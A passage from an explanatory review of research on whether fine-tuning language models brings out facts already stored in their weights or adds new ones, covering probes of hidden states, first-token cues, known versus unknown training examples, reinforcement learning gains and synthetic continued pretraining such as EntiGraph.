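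In 2024, Berglund and colleagues documented the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails when the question starts from B. GPT-5's success rate on encoded facts drops from 82.9 per cent on direct questions to 74 per cent on reversed ones. When the models could choose from four answers, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and have trouble only with producing the answer.

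A model could produce the multiple-choice result without storing the fact in both directions. If it stores only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, it could use that link to check each of the four bands in turn. A model can also guess the right option. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, on four-option questions about events that took place after the models' release. It excluded every question that any of the models ever answered correctly without options. The largest model still chose the right option about 44 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance.

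The direction in which a model stores a fact affects whether fine-tuning has to add knowledge or only expose it. A model that links the drug tarvolin to hearing loss may still fail when a doctor describes a patient's hearing loss and asks which drug could be responsible. Training on notes that mention the symptom before the drug would add the link from hearing loss to tarvolin if the weights lack it, or expose that link if they already hold it.

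### What thinking recovers

When a model thinks before answering, it writes more text, but its weights do not change and it receives no documents, so any fact it states only after thinking must come from its weights. In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model encodes but does not know directly, and fewer than 20 per cent of the facts it does not encode. The gains are largest where direct recall is weakest. Recall rises by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones for GPT-5.

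A model that thinks before answering may work out the right answer without having stored it. It could recall that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk put on early gigs by new Manchester bands, and infer that Oasis played there. Calderon and colleagues think this is rare, because each of their facts is a single link that needs no chain of reasoning and because thinking helps much less when the fact isn't encoded. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, as they partly concede, a model that failed to store a fact has probably also failed to store the related facts it would need to infer it.

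They also considered whether thinking merely makes the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right. In the models trained to think, the answers became more consistently correct, which extra variety cannot explain. But the Gemma models, which are not trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step, produced the right answer at least once for more questions and consistently for fewer.

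### Could the passage give the answer away?

The claim that these models encode nearly everything rests on a test in which they complete a passage of about 100 words, and a passage that long might let a model guess the answer. If so, some of the facts counted as stored but not recalled were never stored. The figures for thinking would also be less reliable, since an answer that is easy to guess from a passage is probably also easy to reason out.

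Calderon and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for answers that a reader could not guess from the preceding text, and only about 36 per cent of its first selection survived further checks. In one item, the passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Nothing in the passage points to that name. The smallest Gemma model completes only 14 per cent of the items, so most passages do not give the answer away. The strongest models still encode nearly all the facts when the threshold for counting a fact as encoded rises from 50 to 99 per cent of answers correct, which guessing would rarely achieve.

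None of this rules out skilled guessing, because a stronger model also draws better inferences from a passage. A more direct check would use passages about events that happened after a model's training ended. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often guessing works.

### Reading a model's hidden states

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unstated facts in the computation itself. They begin with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For a question q, form every possible pair of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer b. Let S be a function that uses the model to give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, as measured by S, is

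K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (total number of pairs)

An external scoring function uses only the model's output probabilities. Three were tested: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model labels a proposed answer as correct. An internal scoring function may also use hidden states, the vectors the network computes before its output. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

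Their internal function is a probe, a linear classifier trained to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Its input is the model's hidden state after processing a question and a candidate answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's maker, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing.

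The probe outperformed every external function for all three models and all four kinds of question. In relative terms, K was on average 40 per cent higher with the probe. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge differs greatly between models of similar size.

One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two correct candidate answers with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma is more likely to generate the correct answer than the wrong one in three of these pairs. The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight, and it ranks "Volvo Buses" highest overall.

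In about 9 per cent of questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts. The share is 7.2 per cent if we count only cases where the model also gave the answer a probability below 1 per cent and never paraphrased it. Repeated sampling would not reveal these facts. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. When the correct answer was added to the 1,000 samples, accuracy reached 32.0 per cent.

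### Does the probe supply the knowledge itself?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might have learned the facts during its training. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions that did not overlap with the test questions. For marriages, they also made sure that no person asked about in one set was an answer in the other, since learning that A is married to B also answers "who is B married to?". Training on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance. The probe is therefore very unlikely to have learned from its training who makes the Volvo B58.

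The classifier that ranks the answers may have learned what correct answers tend to look like. The correct answers in its training data all matched a database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from random sampling. The answers added at test time came from the same database. If the classifier favors the database's naming style, it could rank "Volvo Buses" higher without any knowledge of buses. This would matter most for the answers the model never generated.

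Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a similar problem in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten simple features of the written text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The answers in *Inside-Out*, such as the name of a company or a spouse, offer fewer such clues than whole sentences do, so the problem is probably smaller there.

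The other main experiment suggests that hidden knowledge is often easy to elicit. A model with 0.6 billion weights judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, although half of them did not follow. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with a score of 0.89, but the model was so biased towards "yes" that the difference never changed its answer. Correcting for this bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent, and including four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities almost disappeared.

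A constant bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question, so the bias cancels out. In addition, Villuri and colleagues tested logic puzzles and mazes, not factual recall. For surfacing, it matters little whether the probe finds something that the output probabilities miss, because a model that assigns the right answer a higher probability but states the wrong one also has a fact to surface, and it may need only a small correction.

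Using OLMo 2, Ye and colleagues could check whether a fact was in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues could not do. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 87 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly about entities that appear often in its training data, and 54 per cent about entities that appear exactly once. A probe scored 82 per cent on the frequent entities and 84 per cent on those that appear once. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a failure to retrieve stored facts, but warn that accuracy and probe scores are not directly comparable, so the difference between 84 and 54 does not measure hidden knowledge. Better evidence for hidden knowledge is that accuracy falls by 33 points between the two groups while the probe score barely changes. However, a probe can sometimes detect that a model is unsure of an answer, which would help it spot errors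 even if the model stored nothing about the right answer.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested for unstated knowledge without a probe. They asked 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion weights, questions from three English trivia and search-query collections. They started each reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, so the cue is never the whole answer.

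The cue corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of each model's errors, whereas a random first token made every model worse. The cue corrected more than 40 per cent of errors for all but the three weakest models. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, made 3,058 errors. The cue corrected 47 per cent of them but made 4 per cent of the model's right answers wrong.

Supplying the first token of an answer also gives the model a hint. Someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place may guess Paris if told that the city starts with P. To separate hints from stored facts, Sok and colleagues ran what they call a crossed-cue control on four of the models. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely choices. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, so that the model assigned about the same probability to each question's correct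 first token and to an incorrect one taken from its partner. If the cue worked only as a hint, the model should continue from both tokens with equal confidence.

Both starts changed the model's answer about equally often, in 74 and 78 per cent of questions for Llama 3.1 8B. But all four models continued more confidently from the correct start in 60 to 67 per cent of questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The effect is real but modest. If a model recognises the correct start in some questions and is equally likely to favour either start in the rest, these figures imply that it recognises the correct start in about a fifth to a third of questions. Some of that may reflect partial knowledge, since a model that has stored only that the city is in France could also continue more confidently from "Par" than from "Lon".

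So the share of errors that the cue corrects overstates how many of the missing answers were in the weights. It also gives little guidance on how to retrieve them. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose among the resulting answers by its own scores, accuracy rose only slightly, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer than in the right one.

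### From Wikipedia to specialist domains

Wikipedia is unusually well covered in pretraining data. Calderon and colleagues chose it because developers are likely to give it priority, and even its least visited pages are public and easy to collect. Hospital notes and internal product manuals are neither public nor easy to collect, and a model cannot have encoded a fact that was absent from its training text. The figure of 95 to 98 per cent is therefore probably close to the upper limit for a specialist domain.

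It also comes from some of the largest models in the study, whereas developers who adapt a model themselves often start from a much smaller open one. Gemma 3 4B fails to encode 57 per cent of the Wikipedia facts, and it encodes another 32 per cent but cannot recall them without thinking. Even on Wikipedia, then, a model of that size has more missing facts to add than stored facts to expose. For Gemma 3 27B, the two figures are 23 and 40 per cent, so the balance is reversed.

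These studies show that models can hold facts they do not state, but none of them tested whether training on domain text brings those facts out. Thinking and first-token cues recover facts without changing the weights. Adaptive fine-tuning does change the weights, so it could make stored facts harder to reach as well as easier. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new facts can cause errors about facts a model already knew.

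A model may also store separate copies of a fact for different tasks, rather than one copy that it sometimes fails to retrieve. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* that when a model in training learns to use a fact in one task, it often still cannot use the same fact in another. They traced the different tasks to different subsets of the weights. If completing a passage and answering a question rely on separate copies of a fact, a model that has only the first copy can complete the passage but not answer the question. Training that fixes this failure would then add a second copy to the weights, even though the model's answers would make it look as if training had exposed stored knowledge.

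## Does training on some facts improve recall of others?

Suppose the hospital deletes every note that connects tarvolin with hearing loss, then adapts its model on the remaining notes. If the adapted model lists hearing loss as a side effect and the base model never did, the adapted model either guessed or learned the fact in pretraining. If it learned the fact in pretraining, training on other facts made the model able to recall it.

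A gain on held-out facts like this one would be the strongest evidence for surfacing. Training on one fact could plausibly help with another. Questions about side effects resemble each other, so a model that learns to retrieve stored answers to them for some drugs could do the same for other drugs. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, even a small amount of training on a form of request improved retrieval of facts that had never appeared in that form. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model fine-tuned on some subjects became able to recall stored attributes of other subjects. Both papers used data built for their experiments, and natural text may give different results.

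### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (their word for post-training) teaches the model which formats to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 prompts and responses, with varied prompts but a uniform style of response, and obtained a competitive assistant.

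The superficial alignment hypothesis does not separate surfacing from domain fit, since 1,000 examples could improve a model's answers through either one. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that results like LIMA's show that superficial methods can partly align a model, but not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis never precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so its supporters and critics have often argued about different things. A test that separates surfacing from domain fit needs individual facts and a measure of how well the model knew each one before fine-tuning.

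### Known and unknown training examples

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, built such a measure. They took questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and put each one to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They used ten prompts per question, each with four different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, which makes 170 answers per question. The results sorted the facts into four grades:

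- Highly known (24 per cent of facts): the top answer was right with all ten prompts.
- Maybe known (23 per cent): the top answer was right with some prompts. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan.
- Weakly known (17 per cent): the top answer was always wrong, but at least one sampled answer was right.
- Unknown (36 per cent): no answer was right.

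They then fine-tuned the model on question-answer pairs and tested it on different facts. When half the training examples were unknown, the model learned the known ones much faster. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. A likely reason is that learning a known example requires little change to the weights, which already favour the right answer or make it fairly likely. Each unknown example requires a new association, and learning where one village is doesn't help the model locate another.

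Learning the unknown examples eventually damaged the rest. Held-out accuracy was 43.0 per cent at the best stopping point and 38.8 per cent after 50 passes through the data, when the model had learned everything in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to results from many such runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set, and the equation accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. For questions about relations that never appeared in training, the two coefficients shrank to 3.2 and −3.0 but kept their signs. Training on the locations of some places therefore also affected answers to questions about founders.

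The most useful comparison for judging whether training exposes stored knowledge kept the number of examples constant and changed only their grade. The figures are percentages of held-out questions the model answered correctly.

| Training examples | All facts, best stopping point | All facts, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, after 50 passes | Maybe known facts, best stopping point | Weakly known facts, best stopping point |
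|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 9.0 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 12.1 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 8.6 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 6.5 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 14.1 |

Training on maybe known facts gave the best result overall. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on held-out maybe known facts from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent, with almost no loss elsewhere. Both training sets taught the same answer format, so format does not explain the 9.8-point gain. Perhaps the model learns little from highly known examples beyond the format, because it already answers them correctly. When the model wavers between Punta Gorda and Belmopan, training strengthens whatever internal process favours the stored answer, and that process may also help it recall other facts. Gekhman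 and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning teaches more than style, which goes beyond the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Better guessing could also account for part of the gain. The test used the same 12 relations as the training set, so the maybe known examples may have shown the model which answers are typical for less famous places and people, allowing it to guess better without retrieving anything. Results on the unknown test facts suggest that some of this happened. After 50 passes on unknown examples, the model answered 3.2 per cent of held-out unknown questions correctly, up from 0.6 per cent at the best stopping point, while its accuracy on known facts collapsed. Better guessing alone can hardly account for a gain of almost ten points.

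The last column comes closest to a before-and-after test. By definition, the base model's top answer to a weakly known question was wrong with all ten prompts. After training on maybe known examples, the model answered 12.1 per cent of these questions correctly, against 1.0 per cent of unknown questions. Training seems to have brought out facts the model held weakly. Some of the gain comes from selection, though, because a model with a small chance of answering a question correctly will sometimes fail ten times by luck, and could then succeed on an eleventh attempt without any training.

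The 2024 study used one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated its central experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on held-out highly known facts peaked at 93 per cent within two passes, while the model was learning the question-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed high and ended at 95.8 per cent. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) also found that training on well-known facts improved answers to other questions and that training on little-known facts made them worse. Its explanation is that little-known examples push a model towards shortcuts that override what it has memorised.

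### Half-known identifiers

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, studied facts that are much harder to guess. They used the numerical identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. The identifier for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right identifier for 22 of 800 terms. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi then sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term if at least one answer was right.

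They fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs of terms and identifiers, with five phrasings of each, and tested it after every pass. After 20 passes it had learned 71.9 per cent of the pairs. Terms with latent knowledge did far better:

| | Latent knowledge | No latent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Learned after 20 passes | 98.4% | 69.7% |
| Average time to learn a term | 2.9 passes | 11.4 passes |
| Fastest rate of learning | 21.1% of terms per pass | 9.7% of terms per pass |
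| When that rate occurred | Pass 2 | Pass 4 |

The paper's discussion gives the first row as 100 and 60 per cent. The 60 is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 71.9, because the other results imply that fewer than a tenth of the terms had latent knowledge. The model also learned terms faster when its latent knowledge of them was stronger. Terms it got right in at least 10 per cent of samples took 1.0 pass on average, and the other latent terms took 3.4. After adjusting for how often terms and identifiers appear in the medical literature and in disease annotations, the model was still about 2.7 times as likely to learn a latent term at any given point in training as one without latent knowledge.

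Surfacing predicts this pattern, since a fact already in the weights should need less training than one the model has to store from nothing. But the training data contained the correct identifier for all 800 terms, so the model could have learned every answer from the data. One correct sample in 50 suggests a probability of about 2 per cent, or a loss of 3.9 nats on the whole identifier, compared with 9.9 nats for a random choice among the ontology's 18,961 concepts. Starting from the lower loss would speed up learning whether training exposes a stored fact or finishes storing a partly stored one.

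Related knowledge could produce the same pattern. The model learned terms with many disease annotations faster, even after the adjustment for latent knowledge. It probably knows more about those symptoms, which may make new identifiers for them easier to learn. In that case, training would be adding the identifiers as new knowledge.

To test recall of untrained facts, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used the Gene Ontology, a similar vocabulary for genes and their products. They trained the model on 400 terms and held out another 400, of which it already knew 21. The model got 22 of the other 379 held-out terms (5.8 per cent) right after at least one of the 20 training passes. These gains were concentrated among the 40 or so terms for which it had latent knowledge, and it learned almost none of the rest. After adjustment for popularity, terms with latent knowledge were about 14 times as likely to show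 a gain, with a wide uncertainty range of 4 to 43 times.

These 22 terms are better evidence for surfacing than the 800 trained ones, because the model never saw their identifiers during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also caused forgetting. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms the model initially had right, it got 24 wrong at least once during training. Most of these were held-out terms, because training on a term cut its risk of being forgotten by about 90 per cent. Both counts include terms that changed only briefly, so they do not show whether the final model knew more or fewer held-out identifiers than the base model. Also, if the model has a 10 per cent chance of giving the correct identifier for a term, almost any small change to the weights might make that identifier its top answer. Training another copy on shuffled identifiers would show how often that happens.

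### When more examples make recall worse

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to reach its stored knowledge, a few examples might be enough, and more might do harm. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found some support for this in five Llama models. They had each base model complete sentences about every fact, using 21 templates and ten samples per prompt, and divided the facts into five levels by the share of correct completions. The levels ran from 0, for facts the model never completed correctly, to 4, for facts it completed correctly more than three-quarters of the time. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about ten place-related topics and tested them on other questions about the same topics and about 14 new ones.

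Models trained on 240 examples generally did best. With level 0 facts, Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower after 1,920 examples than after 240. The paper's headline figure is a fall of up to 14 per cent, but this appears to compare 1,920 level 0 examples with 240 level 2 examples, so it combines the effects of using more examples and using facts the model knew less well. Within a single level, the damage could be small. In the runs that Ye and colleagues used for their next experiment, the level 2 score fell from 59.3 to 58.8, and the level 4 score rose from 54.0 to 55.2. The number of examples seems to matter less than whether the model knew the facts in them, which agrees with the PaLM 2 results.

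Ye and colleagues then undid part of the training by returning the weights that fine-tuning had changed most to their original values. Restoring the 20 per cent of weights that had changed most reversed more than 90 per cent of the total change, and it improved every model trained on 1,920 examples when tested on the same topics. The model trained on level 0 facts rose from 45.0 to 54.8 per cent, and to 55.4 per cent with 40 per cent of the weights restored, which is about the score of the model trained on 240 such examples. The best score on these topics, 62.2 per cent, came from the model trained on 1,920 level 2 examples, with 20 per cent of the weights restored. Restoring 60 per cent reduced every model's score to nearly zero.

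The experiment shows that much of the fine-tuning was unnecessary or harmful for factual recall, but not whether the facts stayed in the weights after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have only blocked access to them, in which case undoing the changes surfaced them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) makes a similar distinction between lost access and lost storage. But the restored values come from the base model, which held those facts, so restoration would also have put back any part of a fact that training had overwritten.

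### Gains from reinforcement learning

The clearest gains on held-out facts come from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to rule out the training data as the source of these gains. They searched a large text corpus for each question's subject and answer, then trained on facts whose subject and answer never appeared together and tested on facts whose subject and answer often did. The two groups shared no relations, and the model had failed on every fact in both groups in three attempts.

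After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 8B answered 10.1 per cent of the test questions correctly, and a 30-billion-parameter model answered 7.1 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts produced scores of 0.96 and 0.64 per cent. The starting score was zero partly because the test used questions the model had failed, but the supervised result suggests that luck accounts for only about one percentage point. The training facts cannot have supplied the answers. However, the evidence that Qwen's training data contained the test facts is indirect, because it comes from a search corpus used as a substitute for that data.

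Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, had models answer without writing out any reasoning, and removed every test question about a fact in the training set. Reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning left it almost unchanged, at 29.5. Across three models, reinforcement learning corrected 6 to 13 per cent of the Natural Questions errors for which the right answer had not appeared in 128 earlier samples. With 256 samples, the original models could usually produce the facts that training had brought out, which suggests that training had mostly made answers they could already give more likely.

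Supervised fine-tuning did help on PopQA, a set of questions about less famous subjects, where it raised Llama's accuracy from 23.5 to 29.5 per cent, close to the 31.4 per cent from reinforcement learning. So training on question-answer pairs can also improve answers about other facts, at least for some kinds of question.

An improvement of this sort may still come mostly from a change in answer format. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5 to 63.6 per cent. When they had another model extract the answer from each reply before checking it, the gain was 9.9 points, from 60.1 to 70.0 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the apparent improvement therefore came from replies that already contained the right answer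 before training but did not exactly match the reference.

These gains may not carry over to adaptive fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain depended on repeatedly training the model on its own newly generated answers. One round of training on its own correct answers reached only 2.4 per cent, whereas repeated rounds with new answers reached 9.6 per cent. Domain text contains no such answers. These experiments show that changing the weights can surface facts, but they give little reason to expect that training a model to predict the next word of a clinical note would do the same.

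### The missing experiment on domain text

The studies above train models on questions with answers or on terms with identifiers, not on raw text. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on raw domain text and then tests its recall of facts that were in its pretraining data but not in that text.

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) come close to testing whether training on some facts improves recall of others. They continued pretraining three models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages and, after every pass, asked ten questions about each of 100 people and places. Perplexity fell steadily while factual recall rose and fell. But the questions came from the training pages, so any gain in recall could be new knowledge.

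Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, then on biographies of new people, and tested whether the models still recalled facts about the earlier people, which the later text did not contain. Recall of those facts deteriorated quickly. This is only weak evidence against surfacing, because the biographies followed templates and the test asked for facts in much the same form as the training text. The models may already have been able to state most of the facts they had stored, which would leave little for further training to bring out.

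General benchmarks also show no broad improvement. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), training on newer text left each model's average over 13 tasks within one percentage point of its starting value. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025), scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 65.0 to 64.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 62.3 to 60.7 per cent for Mistral 7B. These results don't rule out that training exposes stored knowledge within a domain, because few of the questions concern the subject of the new text and multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to recall.

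Domain text that contains questions and answers, such as exam guides and support forums, might do more to help a model recall facts. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing questions about some facts into pretraining improved a model's memory for other facts, while adding the questions later, during instruction tuning, did not. Adaptive fine-tuning falls between these stages, and the result does not show which one it resembles.

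### Designing a held-out fact test

A direct test would use a model with public pretraining data, such as OLMo 2. Researchers would choose medical facts that appear in that data and sort them by whether the base model has encoded them, for instance by having it complete the original passages. They would then remove every statement of those facts from the adaptation text, train one copy of the model on the remaining text, and prepare a second copy as a control.

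The control model has to learn the answer format without learning from the domain. Both copies of the model could train on the same short set of general-knowledge questions, phrased and graded exactly like the medical ones, while only one also trains on the medical text. The control could train on an equal amount of text from an unrelated field, to account for any effect of further training itself. Teaching the control false medical answers in the right format would not work as well. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B's accuracy was 10.8 per cent after training on shuffled answers and 28.8 per cent after training on true ones. The shuffled answers had the same format but also trained the model to be wrong, so the difference between the scores exaggerates how much the true facts contributed.

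Let A be the adapted model's accuracy and C the control's, each measured on held-out facts that the base model had encoded (E) and on held-out facts it had not (N). An estimate of surfacing is

S = [A(E) − C(E)] − [A(N) − C(N)]

The second bracket removes gains unrelated to stored knowledge, such as those from better guessing. Suppose the adapted model answered 40 per cent of the encoded facts correctly and the control answered 30 per cent, while on facts not encoded they scored 6 and 4 per cent. The estimate would be (40 − 30) − (6 − 4) = 8 percentage points.

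Guessing may not help equally with both groups, so it is worth checking which facts a model could predict from the training data alone. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) did this by training models with freshly randomised weights on the same data and setting aside every test fact that any of them got right. In one example, a set of prompts led the model to answer that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in London, the most common answer in the training data, when the right answer was Oslo. The same guess would have looked like knowledge on a question whose answer was London.

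Researchers would also need to sort the facts with one set of prompts and measure accuracy with another, so that a lucky second attempt isn't counted as surfacing. They should count facts gained and facts lost separately. Removing the held-out facts from the training text would probably take the most work, because a search for "hearing loss" would miss a note that says "ototoxicity" or that a patient on tarvolin had started asking the nurses to speak up.

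## Can training on a corpus add facts the model lacked?

If a fine-tuned model states a fact that researchers invented, or one from a document that appeared after its pretraining, fine-tuning must have added the fact unless the model guessed it. Many developers doubt that this works, and *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) describes a common belief that fine-tuning is good for teaching a model a tone or format but bad for teaching it facts.

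### Invented biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people. A program gave each person a unique name and randomly chose a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The employer determined the city where the person worked. The program then wrote each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence's template from about 50. One of these people, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and works for Meta, none of which can be inferred from her name.

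Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to an attribute, they predicted the attribute's first token more than 99 per cent of the time. But they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million weights still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

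Variety did help:

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each attribute from the model's hidden state at several points in a biography. In the models that had one biography per person, a classifier applied just after the person's name identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time, barely above chance, while one applied just before the employer's name was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it (this birth date, this city, this university) and not to the person. A question supplies only the person's name, so it does not prompt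 the model to recall the employer. The models did best on birth dates, at 33 per cent, because the birth date always came straight after the name.

When the wording and order vary, only the name reliably precedes the employer. In the models trained on five varied biographies, the classifiers could identify all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the name appeared.

By the definitions used earlier for Wikipedia facts, the models trained on one biography per person had encoded the facts but could not recall them, even after fine-tuning on questions. Whether later training can surface a fact may therefore depend on how the original text presented it. If the base model in the hospital example saw one case report on tarvolin and hearing loss, it may have linked the hearing loss to the report's opening sentences rather than to the drug.

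Real models probably do better than this, because they have already trained on varied text before adaptation. When Allen-Zhu and Li included many varied biographies of some people in the training data, the model also recalled more about people with only one biography. Mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining also raised accuracy on the other half, to 86.6 per cent with a single biography per person.

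### EntiGraph

A company with a small set of documents usually has only one version of each fact. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, had a language model write the other versions. They used 265 articles and short books from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, which together contain 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps, followed by training and a test:

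1. GPT-4 Turbo lists the important people, places and concepts in a document.
2. For pairs and groups of three from the list, GPT-4 Turbo describes how they relate to each other in that document. The prompt includes the document, to discourage the model from making things up.
3. Llama 3 8B trains on the resulting 455 million tokens for two passes, with some general web text mixed in to limit forgetting.
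4. The adapted model answers 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents. Each question gives the title and author but not the text.

With a mathematics textbook, for example, the first step might list "vector" and "linear space", and the second might produce a paragraph explaining that a vector is an element of a linear space.

| Model | No documents supplied | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
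| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Training on the EntiGraph text gave about 80 per cent of the improvement that came from retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Each doubling of the text, up to the full 455 million tokens, raised accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged its general English, and that one version of each fact was too little to learn from. Paraphrases of the documents improved accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph did, and the team stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

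EntiGraph's text contains no facts beyond those in the documents, apart from any errors or outside knowledge that GPT-4 Turbo slips in. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple mathematical model. They treat a document as a set of links between entities. If the document links A to B in one place and B to C in another, a model trained on it memorises those two links but not the link from A to C. GPT-4 Turbo can work out the third link and write it down, and the smaller model can then memorise that too. After t rounds of writing, the share of links that the smaller model knows is approximately

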